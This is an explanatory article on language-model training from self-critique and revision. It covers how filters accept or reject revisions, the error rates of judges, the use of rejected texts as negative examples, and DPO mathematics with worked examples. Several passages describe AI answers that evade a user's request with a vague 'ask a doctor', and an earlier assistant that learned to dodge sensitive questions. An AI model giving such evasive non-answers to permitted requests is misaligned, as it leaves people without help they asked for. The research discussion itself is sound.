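# Rejected revisions as negative examples in language model training

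## How revisions are filtered and what is thrown away

Developers train language models partly on text that language models wrote. In one common method, a model answers a prompt, criticises its answer and rewrites it. The rewrite then serves as an example of what the model should have written. Rewriting does not always improve the answer, so in many methods a second model, an automatic test or a person checks each rewrite before it is used for training. Developers usually discard the rejected rewrites, but some researchers now argue that these are useful training data.

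### One prompt from start to finish

In an invented example, a user writes that they have started smoking again after two years and want to stop before a wedding in June. The model's first answer, the *original*, has two paragraphs on lung disease and how let down the family must feel, and mentions nicotine patches only in the last line. The developer's written principle for such cases is to help people with their own decisions without moralising. A model reads the prompt, the original and the principle, then writes a *critique*, which explains what is wrong with the answer and how to fix it. Here, the user has already decided to quit, so the answer should replace the lecture with a plan.

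The model then writes a *revision*. Sampling from a language model is random, so two revisions based on the same critique differ. The first includes a quit date three weeks before the wedding, patches paired with gum for sudden cravings, and a telephone quitline. The second contains only a remark that everyone's circumstances differ and a recommendation to ask a doctor. Both leave out the lecture, but the second is useless to the person who asked.

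The *filter* is whatever accepts or rejects a revision. A good one accepts the plan and rejects the evasion. A judge told to look only for moralising would accept both, so the wording of its instructions matters. In *Statutory AI* (2026), which scores answers revised against articles of law, the judge treats harmfulness as the main criterion but also marks down an answer that has become purely evasive. Some pipelines also check beforehand whether the original needs revising. *Reflect* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the model rate its own original answer from 1 to 5 on each principle and rewrite it only if some rating falls below 3, partly because needless rewriting can spoil a good answer.

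The training set pairs each accepted revision with the bare prompt and leaves out the original answer and the critique, so the model learns to produce the revised answer in one step instead of three. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) needs only two prompt templates for this. One asks for a rationale and a short list of required changes, and the other asks for a rewrite using only that critique. The resulting pairs of prompt and revised answer go straight into fine-tuning.

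### What a training step does to a text

Supervised fine-tuning means further training of an existing model on example answers. A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these. Since products of many small numbers are awkward, practitioners take logarithms and add. For an answer *y* with *T* tokens to a prompt *x*,

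log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}).

If a three-token answer has token probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is 0.09 and its log-probability, the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, is about −2.4. Log-probabilities closer to zero mean the text is more likely. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to assign a higher log-probability to every answer in the training set.

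Training raises the log-probability of the quitting plan in small steps. The gradient gives, for each adjustable parameter of the model, how fast the log-probability would change if that parameter moved a little. Each step moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that raises the log-probability. After enough steps, the model is more likely to write the quitting plan, and to write similar things for other prompts.

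Probabilities over all possible answers sum to one, so if supervised fine-tuning makes the accepted plan more likely, some other answers must become less likely, but the training doesn't specify which. The evasive revision might become less likely, or it might become more likely because, like the accepted plan, it is polite and doesn't lecture. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts supervised fine-tuning with methods that compare whole responses and also show the model which ones to avoid.

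Several of those methods need a frozen reference model, which is a copy of the model made before training and kept unchanged. The difference between the log-probabilities that the two copies assign to a text shows how far training has moved the model on that text. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one, measures both answers this way. *Q-Reflector* (2026), for example, sums the log-probabilities over every token of the response, including the end marker, and leaves out the prompt. Fine-tuning on accepted revisions alone doesn't need a reference model.

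### Hard filtering and its relatives

*Hard filtering* means fine-tuning only on the accepted revisions and discarding the rest. It descends from a procedure that Lambert calls rejection sampling, which uses ordinary sampled answers and involves no critique. In rejection sampling, the developer picks a set of prompts and a reward model (a model that scores answers), samples perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, and runs supervised fine-tuning on the highest-scoring ones.

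Filtering can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall, and the two methods discard different answers. Lambert compares them using five prompts with four answers each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt retains one that scored 0.6, because no other answer to that prompt scored higher, and drops one that scored 0.7, because another answer to the same prompt scored 0.9. Keeping the five best answers overall retains the 0.7 answer and drops the 0.6 one, which leaves one prompt with no training example. Both methods discard fifteen of the twenty answers.

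In mathematics the filter is simpler, since a program can compare the final answer with a known one. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, had a model write out its reasoning for each question, fine-tuned it on the reasoning that ended in the right answer, and repeated the process. They showed that this resembles reinforcement learning with a reward of one for a right answer and zero for a wrong one. Because the reward multiplies the gradient, failed attempts contribute nothing, and the loop stalls once the model stops solving new problems. To fix this, they gave the model the correct answer as a hint on problems it had failed, let it reason towards that answer, and trained it on the new reasoning as though there had been no hint. The failed attempts themselves were still left out of the training set.

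*Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Yuan, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The researchers sampled 100 solutions per question on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. With a 7-billion-parameter model, about 53 of the 100 were correct, but only about five used distinct sets of equations, and the researchers kept only those five. Fine-tuning with them raised accuracy from 35.9% to 41.7%. A 33-billion-parameter model produced nearly 89 correct solutions per question, but fewer than three were distinct, and its accuracy did not improve. The discards in this line of work therefore include many correct solutions that repeated others.

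*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a model for agents that act in the physical world, uses this kind of filtering between two rounds of reinforcement learning, with a language model rejecting incoherent or repetitive reasoning. *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) describes a model that reorders lists of items. The model samples eight responses for each prompt, and a checker keeps at most the first one that passes. That left 1,940 responses covering 32.33% of the prompts, which implies about 6,000 prompts and 48,000 samples, of which 4% were kept. Some of the discarded responses may have been good, because once one passed, the checker kept none of the others for that prompt, whatever their quality.

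### Filters on revisions

None of those filters judged a revision against a principle. The historical example of using principles is *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, but neither its introduction nor its methods section describes a filter for revisions. *Constitutional AI* began with 182,831 prompts, most of them model-generated, designed to draw out harmful answers. A model trained only to be helpful answered each prompt, then critiqued and revised its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random from a set of sixteen. The first stage of training fine-tuned a pretrained model on these revisions, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The introduction mentions only the final revisions, whereas the methods section mentions revisions from every round.

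Bai and colleagues scored the revisions with preference models (reward models trained on people's comparisons of answers). Harmlessness scores rose with each round of revision, while helpfulness scores fell. The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were still generally less harmful than the originals. A filter might have been useful, but the choice of filter would have mattered. Their earlier assistant had learned to dodge sensitive questions because the crowdworkers who compared its answers had rewarded dodging, and people who judged that way would have accepted the evasive reply about smoking.

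Bai and colleagues used negative examples, texts that training makes less likely or teaches a model to recognise as worse, only in the second stage. The fine-tuned model from the first stage wrote two new answers to each prompt, and a feedback model judged which one better fitted a randomly chosen principle. These comparisons trained a preference model, which supplied the reward for reinforcement learning. The researchers never paired an original with its own revision, so the first stage's texts never served as negatives.

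*SELF* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) applies a hard filter to the revisions themselves. The model first learns from annotated examples to give feedback and refine answers. It then answers new prompts, refines its answers, judges the refined versions and trains only on those it rates good enough. The paper reports a 6.82% gain on GSM8K over ordinary fine-tuning for the whole loop.

*Refine-n-Judge* (Cayir, Tao and colleagues, 2025) moved the filter inside the rewriting loop. A single model, Meta's Llama 3.3-70B in the paper's example, writes feedback on an answer, rewrites it, and then compares the old and new versions on accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and relevance, with their order swapped to counter position bias. If the model prefers the new version, it rewrites that version in the next round. The loop stops when the model prefers the old version, or after ten rounds.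 This produces a chain of answers, each preferred to the one before it, and fine-tuning uses only the last.

The rejected rewrite that ends a chain goes unused. Every chain that stops before the cap produces exactly one, so the 78,000 starting prompts could produce a large collection. The earlier rewrites in each chain also go unused, although their order already provides a ranking.

In comparisons by four judge models, answers from the 8-billion-parameter model tuned on the revised, filtered data beat those of the same model tuned on the unrevised data 62% to 69% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter version won 69% to 72% of the time. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a judge model compares answers to general instructions, the smaller model rose from 79.3 to 84.8. For the larger one, the paper's table gives a rise from 88.2 to 90.5, but its text gives the second figure as 91.8. Language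 models made all of these judgments, and the most favourable judge was Llama 3.3-70B itself. The results also don't isolate the filter's effect, because the comparison is with unrevised data.

In a separate test, Cayir and colleagues ran the rewriter with and without the judge and asked GPT-4 which final answer was better. The two versions did about equally well after one or two rounds. With more rounds, the version with the judge won up to 72.5% of the time, because unchecked rewriting made answers longer and eventually worse. But most of the 78,000 prompts needed only one or two rewrites, so rewriting each answer exactly once might have worked nearly as well for much of this dataset.

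The judge became less consistent later in a chain of rewrites. When shown the same pair repeatedly, it repeated its first verdict 100% of the time for the first rewrite and about 80% of the time for the fourth. When it compared the last accepted answer with the rejected one, agreement was close to 50%, so by this judge's verdicts the rejected text was about as good as the text in the training set.

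### For and against the bin

That last result is a decent argument for discarding rejected revisions. If a rejected revision is no worse than the accepted one, hard filtering loses only a spare example, while training against it pushes the model away from good text. The same holds for a clear *false reject*, a good revision that the filter turns down. If the quitting plan is discarded, the model may still learn the same lesson from another prompt, but training against the plan teaches the model to avoid giving plans.

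Discarding rejected texts is also simple and stable. It uses the ordinary fine-tuning loss, with no reference model and no pairs to construct. *RIFT* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that giving rejected texts a negative weight in that loss quickly goes wrong. The log-probability of a text has no lower limit, so training can always improve the loss by making an improbable text even less probable. Lowering a text's probability from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand improves the loss as much as lowering it from certainty to one in a hundred. Training becomes dominated by these reductions, which wreck what the model learned from the good examples.

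Critics of hard filtering object first to how much generated text it wastes. Liu and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model to sample eight solutions to each of 4,000 problems from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems. Of the 32,000 solutions, 21,419 were wrong, so hard filtering would have discarded two thirds of them. On an easier set of problems the share was 29%, so filtering discards more when the problems are harder.

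Rejected solutions can also indicate why a model fails. In *Beyond Rejection Sampling*, Deng, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined one model's repeated attempts at the same mathematics problems. On some problems it rarely failed and its wrong answers were all different, which suggests slips. On others it often failed and kept giving the same wrong answer, which suggests a fixed misunderstanding. A training set of correct solutions does not show this difference. But learning from failures has proved difficult. When Yuan and colleagues tried early on to train a reviser on sampled solutions paired with correct ones, accuracy rose only from 35.90% to 36.09%. Later work has had more success. For instance, V-STaR trains a checker on right and wrong solutions together, according to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025).

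Most of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the filter is nearly always right about the final answer. There is much less evidence for revisions judged against written principles. The newest example, *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (Bell, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does train on rejected revisions. The model writes a draft, a critique and a revision in one pass. A judge model compares the revision with the draft, and the training penalises the model if the revision loses. The draft is also compared with one from the untrained model, which stops the model from winning by writing bad drafts. The trained models beat the same models when only prompted to critique and revise in 67% to 87% of comparisons, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the penalty from the rest of the training.

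A penalty on rejected revisions is only as reliable as the judge that rejects them. With hard filtering, a judge that mistakes evasion for tact adds some evasive answers to the training set and removes some helpful ones. If rejected revisions are also used as negative examples, the same judge trains the model against the helpful answers it rejected. Preference pairs, reward weights and trained critics use rejected revisions differently, but the question for each is whether it gets more useful training signal from an imperfect filter than hard filtering does, or mainly trains the filter's mistakes into the model more directly.

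## What a rejection says about a revision

A filter can reject a revision because the revision is worse than the original, because it scores below a fixed threshold, or because the filter's confidence is too low to accept it. A training set that stores only the verdict doesn't distinguish between these reasons, but only the first is by itself evidence that the model should become less likely to write the text.

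### Worse, below the mark, or uncertain

Suppose a judge scores answers to the smoker's prompt out of 10, and the developer sets the pass mark at 6. The original lecture scores 3 and the evasive revision scores 2. Another revision, a rough plan with a quit date but nothing about cravings, scores 5. Both revisions fail, but only the evasive one is worse than the model's original lecture. If training makes the rough plan less likely, the lost probability goes to other answers, many of which will be lectures.

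The original is a sample of what the model already writes. Rejecting a revision in favour of the original therefore shows that the revision is worse than the model's usual output, which a low score alone doesn't establish.

Revisions that score the same as the original answer need separate treatment. *Self-Taught Self-Correction for Small Language Models* (2025) compares two rules for accepting corrected answers. One accepts a correction only if it earns a higher reward than the first answer. The other also accepts a correction that earns the same reward, if the first answer was already good enough. When the first answer and the correction are both right, the stricter rule rejects a correct revision.

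A fixed threshold is useful when an answer has no other answer to compare it with. *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback* (2025) labels such answers as winning if their reward exceeds a threshold and losing otherwise. The paper proves that a suitable threshold exists, with high probability, once the reward model scores winners far enough above losers. This condition is harder to meet when prompts differ in difficulty, because the best answer available on a hard prompt can fall below a single threshold, as happened in Lambert's example when only the five best answers overall were kept.

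When the filter is uncertain, a rejection is better evidence about the filter than about the text. *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026) postpones the decision in such cases. The model answers each unlabelled question several times. Consistent answers go into the training set, moderately inconsistent ones get a second check, and the most uncertain questions wait for a later round. *Q-Reflector*, which trains a model to judge the effect of actions on a computer screen, leaves out inputs whose labels remain in dispute. The judge in Refine-n-Judge could neither postpone a decision nor leave an input out, so many of its rejections at the end of a chain reflected uncertainty, even though they took the form of a comparison with the previous answer.

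### A thousand revisions

A filter that makes the right comparison still makes mistakes. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 revisions, 600 are better than their originals and 400 are worse. The filter accepts 80% of the good revisions and 20% of the bad ones. Of the 560 revisions it accepts, 480 are good and 80 are bad, so 86% of the acceptances are correct. Of the 440 it rejects, 320 are bad and 120 are good, so 73% of the rejections are correct.

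A stricter filter accepts only 50% of the good revisions and 5% of the bad ones. Of the 320 it accepts, 94% are good. But the 680 it rejects now include 300 good revisions, and only 56% are bad. The stricter filter gives a smaller, cleaner training set to a developer who discards the rejections, but training against them would push the model away from good revisions almost as often as from bad ones.

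The general formula needs three numbers. Let *g* be the share of revisions that are good, *a* the share of good revisions that the filter accepts, and *b* the share of bad revisions that it accepts. Then

share of rejections that are right = (1 − g)(1 − b) / [(1 − g)(1 − b) + g(1 − a)].

Real filters make both kinds of mistake, in very different proportions. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of the checkers that supply rewards in reinforcement learning, most of them for mathematics. A language model checking answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems, accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A reward model called AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2.0% of wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of right ones, in a test whose wrong answers were artificially corrupted. The table applies these rates to the same batch of 1,000 revisions and adds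 an invented lenient filter, which accepts 95% of the good revisions and 50% of the bad ones.

| Filter | Accepted | Good among accepted | Rejected | Bad among rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 560 | 86% | 440 | 73% |
| Stricter | 320 | 94% | 680 | 56% |
| More lenient | 770 | 74% | 230 | 87% |
| Language-model checker | 637 | 79% | 363 | 73% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 373 | 98% | 627 | 63% |

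J, a common measure of a filter's quality, is the share of good revisions the filter accepts minus the share of bad revisions it accepts. It is zero when the filter does no better than chance. The stricter and the more lenient filter both have a J of 0.45, but 56% of the stricter filter's rejections are correct, compared with 87% of the more lenient filter's. J alone therefore doesn't show whether a filter's rejections would make good negative examples.

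Rule-based mathematics checkers are a practical example of graders whose acceptances are more reliable than their rejections. According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of right answers on average. *TinyV* (2025) used language models to re-examine 226,000 answers that one such checker had marked wrong, and found that 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. The checker had rejected most of these because of their language, formatting or notation.

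Rejected revisions become less reliable as negative examples when the reviser improves, even if the filter stays the same. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that a checker's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, depends on how common right answers are. Similarly, the share of rejections that are right depends on how common bad revisions are. If the reviser improves until 900 of the 1,000 revisions are good, the filter in the running example rejects 180 good revisions and 80 bad ones, so only 31% of its rejections are right.

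Average error rates also don't show which problems the mistakes occur on. One checker in the survey, which worked without a reference answer, rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A filter like this would supply many false negatives on hard prompts, where good answers are scarce.

There is less evidence on filters that apply written criteria. In Gupta and Joshi's test on medical rubrics, a weak judge passed 10.3% of unmet criteria and failed 6.8% of met ones, as measured against a panel of stronger models. If those rates held for whole revisions, about 90% of its rejections in the running example would be right. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found two common mistakes in stronger judges. Some produced false accepts by treating partial evidence as full satisfaction of a criterion,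 and some produced false rejects by adding requirements that the rubric didn't contain. A judge that adds requirements might reject the plan for quitting smoking because it doesn't recommend a doctor, although the principle requires only help without moralising. Three leading judges shared only 16% to 21% of their errors on average, so changing the judge would change which good revisions become negatives.

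### Separate thresholds for accepting and rejecting

One threshold cannot make both the accepted and rejected sets clean, so a developer can use two. In the running example, the strict filter's threshold would pick the positives and the lenient filter's would pick the negatives. That leaves 320 accepted revisions, 94% of them good, and 230 rejected ones, 87% of them bad. The remaining 450 would go unused. Of these, 270 are good and 180 are bad, so they are 60% good, the same as the unfiltered batch, and a middling score from this filter doesn't help predict whether a revision is good.

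*DiCaP* (2025), a method for training classifiers on partly labelled data, derives one threshold from the confidence scores of known positives and another from those of known negatives, and treats predictions that fall between the two as uncertain. A developer of revision filters could do the same with a few hundred revisions that people have compared with their originals.

The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), from a Japanese language-model project, describes a simpler version for ordinary sampled answers. A judge scores several answers to each prompt, usually from 1 to 10 for helpfulness. The developers pair the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one, discard the rest, and keep only pairs whose scores differ widely. They also drop pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, because the model might otherwise learn to prefer answers of a particular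 length.

Keeping only pairs with a large gap between the chosen and rejected answers reduces labeling errors on both sides. Selecting pairs only by confidence in the chosen answer would leave the errors among the rejected answers. However, requiring a large gap also removes close comparisons, which may be the ones that would still help a fairly good model.

### Three ways to pair the texts

A preference pair needs two answers to the same prompt, and an original answer and its revisions can be paired in three ways. Each reversed pair, in which the chosen answer is actually the worse one, trains the model to prefer the worse answer, though how strongly depends on the training method.

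Ranking an accepted revision above its original is a mistake when the revision is a false accept, which happens in 80 of 560 pairs (14%) in the running example. Ranking an original above its rejected revision is a mistake when the revision is a false reject, which happens in 120 of 440 pairs (27%).

The developer can also rank an accepted revision above a rejected revision of the same original. If the filter's errors are independent, this ranks a bad revision above a good one only when both verdicts are wrong, which happens about 4% of the time (14% of 27%). With two revisions per prompt, about half the prompts would yield one accepted and one rejected revision. The table also shows the rates for the stricter filter and for the strict and lenient thresholds used together.

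| Pair | Running example | Stricter filter | Two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted revision over original: reversed | 14% | 6% | 6% |
| Original over rejected revision: reversed | 27% | 44% | 13% |
| Accepted over rejected revision: bad above good | 4% | 3% | 1% |
| Accepted over rejected revision: both good | 23% | 41% | 12% |

The 4% understates the share of reversed pairs, because it leaves out pairs in which both revisions are better than the original or both are worse. In the running example, both revisions are good in 23% of accepted-over-rejected pairs and both are bad in another 10%. The filter's verdicts don't reliably indicate which revision in these pairs is better. If the order is right half the time, another 17% of all pairs are reversed, which brings the total to about 21%. Many of these reversals will be mild, since both revisions fall on the same side of the original,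 but the model still learns to avoid some good revisions.

*Q-Reflector* builds pairs of this kind by checking answers against audited labels. It samples five responses per input, pairs responses that reach the right verdict with ones that reach the wrong one, and uses at most two rejected responses per input. Both responses in a pair must be complete and in the required format, so the model can't learn to tell them apart by formatting errors. The 880 training examples yielded 559 pairs. Correctness was judged only by the verdict, so a chosen response could still contain a wrong explanation.

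The 4% also assumes that the filter's errors are independent, but they may not be for two answers to the same prompt. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to one prompt), Xin (2026) sampled eight answers to each of 24,998 mathematics problems and found that the checker's errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By a standard formula from survey sampling, eight verdicts with that correlation carry as much information as about 1.7 independent ones (8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53)). The correlation was near zero for answers with units and 0.69 for answers with square roots. Part of the correlation may come from the difficulty of the shared prompt, which Xin didn't separate from the effect of shared answer formats.

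A judge's errors on revisions of the same prompt could be correlated in a more harmful way. A judge that mistakes evasion for tact will both accept the evasive reply about smoking and reject the plan. If errors in the running example had Xin's correlation and fell equally on good and bad revisions, the share of pairs that rank a bad revision above a good one would rise from 4% to 12%. If the filter were wrong about every revision for a fifth of the prompts and right about all the others, the share would reach 20%.

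Checker errors that all go in one direction have a different effect. A checker that cannot read a certain format rejects every correct answer written in it. If eight revisions of a wrong answer all correct it in that format, none is accepted, so no accepted revision can be paired with a rejected one. But pairing the original with each revision, and marking the original as better, would create eight pairs in which a wrong answer is preferred to a correct one.

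### Answers that suit another prompt

A response can be rightly rejected for one prompt and still be a good answer to another. For example, the evasive reply about smoking, which advises seeing a doctor, would suit a user who asked whether nicotine patches are safe with a particular heart drug.

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidirectional Preference Synthesis*, tested what happens when training ignores this. They took 2,000 prompts with requirements such as a paragraph count or a keyword to include, and sampled three answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. Of the 6,000 answers, 3,420 met some but not all of the requirements. A stronger model wrote hints on what to fix, and the small model rewrote its answers. This gave 1,443 pairs in which a successful revision was preferred to a failed original. The rejected texts in these pairs are originals, but the same problem can arise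 with rejected revisions.

When a failed answer was truthful, safe and complete, the stronger model wrote a new prompt that the answer did satisfy. For example, when asked which country has the world's largest clock, the small model wrote about the world's largest country, so the stronger model changed the question to which country is the largest. Under the new prompt, the failed answer becomes the chosen one. After validation, 282 of these flipped pairs joined the 1,443 ordinary ones for DPO.

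The researchers then tested 146 held-out pairs under new prompts that suited the failed answer, and measured which answer training had favoured relative to the frozen reference model. Training on ordinary pairs alone favoured the suitable answer in only 6.8% of cases. The model had mostly learned to avoid answers like the failed ones whatever the prompt, even though every training pair included the prompt. Adding the flipped pairs raised the figure to 62.3%, while the ranking under the original prompts stayed almost perfect. The average margin under the new prompts was still close to zero, so the flipped pairs mostly cancelled this general avoidance rather than teaching a strong opposite preference.

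Controls suggest that the match between prompt and answer matters. Repeating 282 of the ordinary pairs left the figure at 6.8%, while flipped pairs with mechanically altered requirements raised it to 32.9%. In a blind check, most human annotators agreed with the flipped preference in 99% of 200 held-out cases.

The effect also appeared in everyday use. On a test of instructions given over three turns in eight languages, the untrained model scored 69.5 on the last turn, the model trained on ordinary pairs scored 66.1, and the model trained on flipped pairs scored 70.5. On another test of instruction following, training on ordinary pairs raised the average answer length from 1,584 tokens to 5,920, while training on flipped pairs raised it to 2,565.

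This still leaves most rejections usable. Of the 2,428 failed answers that met at least half their requirements, only 316 passed the screening for a flipped pair. Those requirements also mostly concerned form, whereas a revision that breaks a moral principle may be a poor answer to any reasonable prompt.

### Near misses that a small repair would save

A fixed cutoff treats a nearly right answer the same as a hopeless one if both score below it. In *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) distinguish the two by trying to repair both. They generated 3,600 solutions to 450 mathematics problems, using eight strategies for each problem. A 7-billion-parameter judge scored each solution from 0 to 1 for correctness, efficiency and coherence.

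The judge scored 1,247 solutions below 0.4. The model that had written them tried to repair each one in up to five rounds. It was told to keep the original strategy and did not see the right answer or the score. It raised 1,095 of the solutions (87.8%) to at least 0.6. The researchers used a fixed cutoff to choose which solutions to repair, but they kept a repair only if it scored higher than the solution it replaced.

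A failed solution paired with its repair is a more precise negative example than the failed solution alone. Since both use the same strategy, the pair teaches the model to avoid the error but not the strategy. However, the same judge that scored the original solution also determines whether the repair succeeded, and repeated attempts give it more chances to accept a wrong repair. The judge's scores correlated with actual correctness at 0.85, which is high but leaves room for error.

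Mohsin and colleagues trained in two stages, first on the choice of strategy and then on pairs of solutions that used the same strategy. The second stage raised one 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, from 66.1% to 69.8%. This gain can't be due to repairs alone, because only 691 of the 2,680 pairs in that stage included one. The researchers also included pairs whose scores differed by less than 0.15 so that the model would learn fine distinctions. Requiring a large score gap would exclude these pairs, which are useful only if the judge can rank them correctly.

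### A revision with one changed word

Suppose the original answer to the smoker includes "you must set a quit date", the revision changes only "must" to "could", and the filter rejects the revision. DPO compares the log-probabilities of the two answers. Each is a sum over tokens, so the terms before the changed word are identical and cancel. The comparison then depends on the probabilities of "must" and "could" and on how each word affects the probability of what follows. If the changed word is what made the revision worse, the pair is a more exact training example than most.

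*StageWell* (2026), a Chinese collection of supportive conversations, aims for this kind of precision. Its rewriting prompt instructs the model to improve only one named quality of a reply and preserve the rest. If the model could improve everything at once, a preference for the rewrite might reflect its tone, detail or merely its length.

A judge is most likely to guess when two texts are almost the same. For example, if they differ only in using "must" or "could", "must" may sound like moralising, while "could" may sound less helpful to someone who has already decided to quit. Before using the rejected revision as a negative example, a developer could repeat the comparison several times with the order swapped. If the verdict changes, the pair should be discarded as too close to judge.

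## Preference pairs built from revisions

Developers usually train on pairs of originals and revisions with DPO. In most published experiments the revision is the chosen text and the original is the rejected one, so rejected revisions seldom appear as negatives. The loss is the same for every kind of pair, however, and its main weakness matters most when the two texts share much of their wording.

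### The loss and one training step

DPO grew out of an older two-stage method. In that method, developers train a reward model on people's comparisons, then use reinforcement learning to raise the language model's reward without letting it drift far from the reference model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the known solution to this problem. The ideal model gives each answer its reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β), rescaled so that all probabilities sum to one. Here r is the answer's reward, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference. Solving for the reward gives

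r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x),

where π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer y for prompt x, π_ref is the same quantity for the frozen reference model, and Z(x) is the rescaling factor. Z is a sum over all possible answers, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it disappears when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt.

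Rafailov and colleagues then assumed that people prefer one answer to another with probability σ(difference in rewards), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Fitting the model to recorded preferences gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ(βΔ), with

Δ = [log π(y_w | x) − log π_ref(y_w | x)] − [log π(y_l | x) − log π_ref(y_l | x)].

The chosen answer is y_w and the rejected one is y_l. The margin Δ measures how much further training has moved the model towards the chosen answer than towards the rejected one. The gradient is

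∇L = −β σ(−βΔ) [∇ log π(y_w | x) − ∇ log π(y_l | x)].

Each training step moves against this gradient, so the bracket pushes the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down. The factor in front scales this push. It is close to β when the model ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one, and close to zero when the model favors the chosen answer by a large margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model's output could degenerate without this factor.

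Suppose the original answer to the smoker has a log-probability of −50 and the revision has one of −62. Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so Δ is zero, even though the model is far more likely to write the original. With β = 0.1, the loss is log 2, or 0.69, and the factor is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.

The effect of one step depends on the two gradients. Suppose the squared length of the gradient is 2,000 for the revision and 3,000 for the original, the inner product of the two gradients is zero, and the step size is 0.01. To a first approximation, the revision's log-probability rises by 0.01 × 0.05 × 2,000 = 1.0 and the original's falls by 0.01 × 0.05 × 3,000 = 1.5. The margin is now 2.5, the loss is 0.58, and the factor for the next step is 0.044.

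The revision is still much less likely than the original, with a log-probability of −61 against −51.5, because DPO measures only the change from the reference model. The factor that scales the updates also shrinks slowly. With β = 0.1, it falls to a tenth of its starting value only when the margin reaches about 29, and by then the odds of the revision against the original have grown several trillionfold.

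### What cancels when two texts share their wording

Suppose the smoker's original and revision both open with the same encouraging sentence and close with the same line about nicotine patches. Between them, the original has the lecture and the revision has the plan. The log-probabilities might divide up like this:

| Passage | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Shared opening | −12 | −12 |
| Lecture or plan | −30 | −45 |
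| Shared last line | −8 | −5 |
| Whole answer | −50 | −62 |

As with the pair that differed by one word, the terms for the shared opening cancel and contribute nothing to the gradient. The terms for the last line don't cancel, even though its words are identical, because the model assigns it a higher probability after a plan than after a lecture.

This concentrates the training signal. Supervised fine-tuning on the revision would raise the probability of every token, including those in an opening that the model already writes, whereas the DPO update comes only from the plan, the lecture and what follows them. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives this as the reason for building pairs from revisions. *StageWell* similarly restricts each rewrite to one quality.

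The drawback is that the loss does nothing to keep the shared opening likely. If the opening's log-probability fell from −12 to −20, the margin and the loss would stay the same, but the model would be about 3,000 times less likely to write either answer. This can happen even though the opening contributes nothing to the update, because the same parameters produce every passage, so a change that makes the lecture less likely can also make the opening more or less likely.

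Real revisions keep less of the original wording than this example does. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4-turbo for minimal revisions of another model's answers and compared the sets of tokens in each pair. On average, the tokens found in both texts made up 43% of those found in either. If both texts have the same number of distinct tokens, about 60% of each text's tokens also appear in the other. Two independent answers from the same model overlapped by 39% on the same measure, so the revisions were only slightly closer. In the example pair they print, exact cancellation ends within the first sentence, where the wording diverges.

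### When both probabilities fall

DPO's loss depends only on the margin, so it can improve while both answers become less likely. Suppose the gradients in the worked step overlap, with an inner product of 2,200 instead of zero. The revision's log-probability then changes by 0.0005 × (2,000 − 2,200) = −0.1 and the original's by 0.0005 × (2,200 − 3,000) = −0.4. The margin grows by 0.3, so the loss improves even though the model is now less likely to write the revision.

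In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) gave the name *likelihood displacement* to a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen answers while the loss improves. Some other text must then become more likely. They call the displacement benign if that text is as good as the chosen answer, and catastrophic if it is much worse.

The simplest experiments in "Unintentional Unalignment: Likelihood Displacement in Direct Preference Optimization" each used a single prompt, which asked the model whether it agreed with a statement, and one-word answers. After DPO training to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability that Llama-3-8B assigned to "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless, because variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. When the smaller OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability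 of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes", the opposite answer, was among the words whose probability rose most.

At each position, a language model produces a vector, and each word in its vocabulary has a vector of its own. The inner product of the two is the word's score, and the scores determine the words' probabilities. DPO moves the model's vector in the direction of the chosen word's vector minus the rejected word's.

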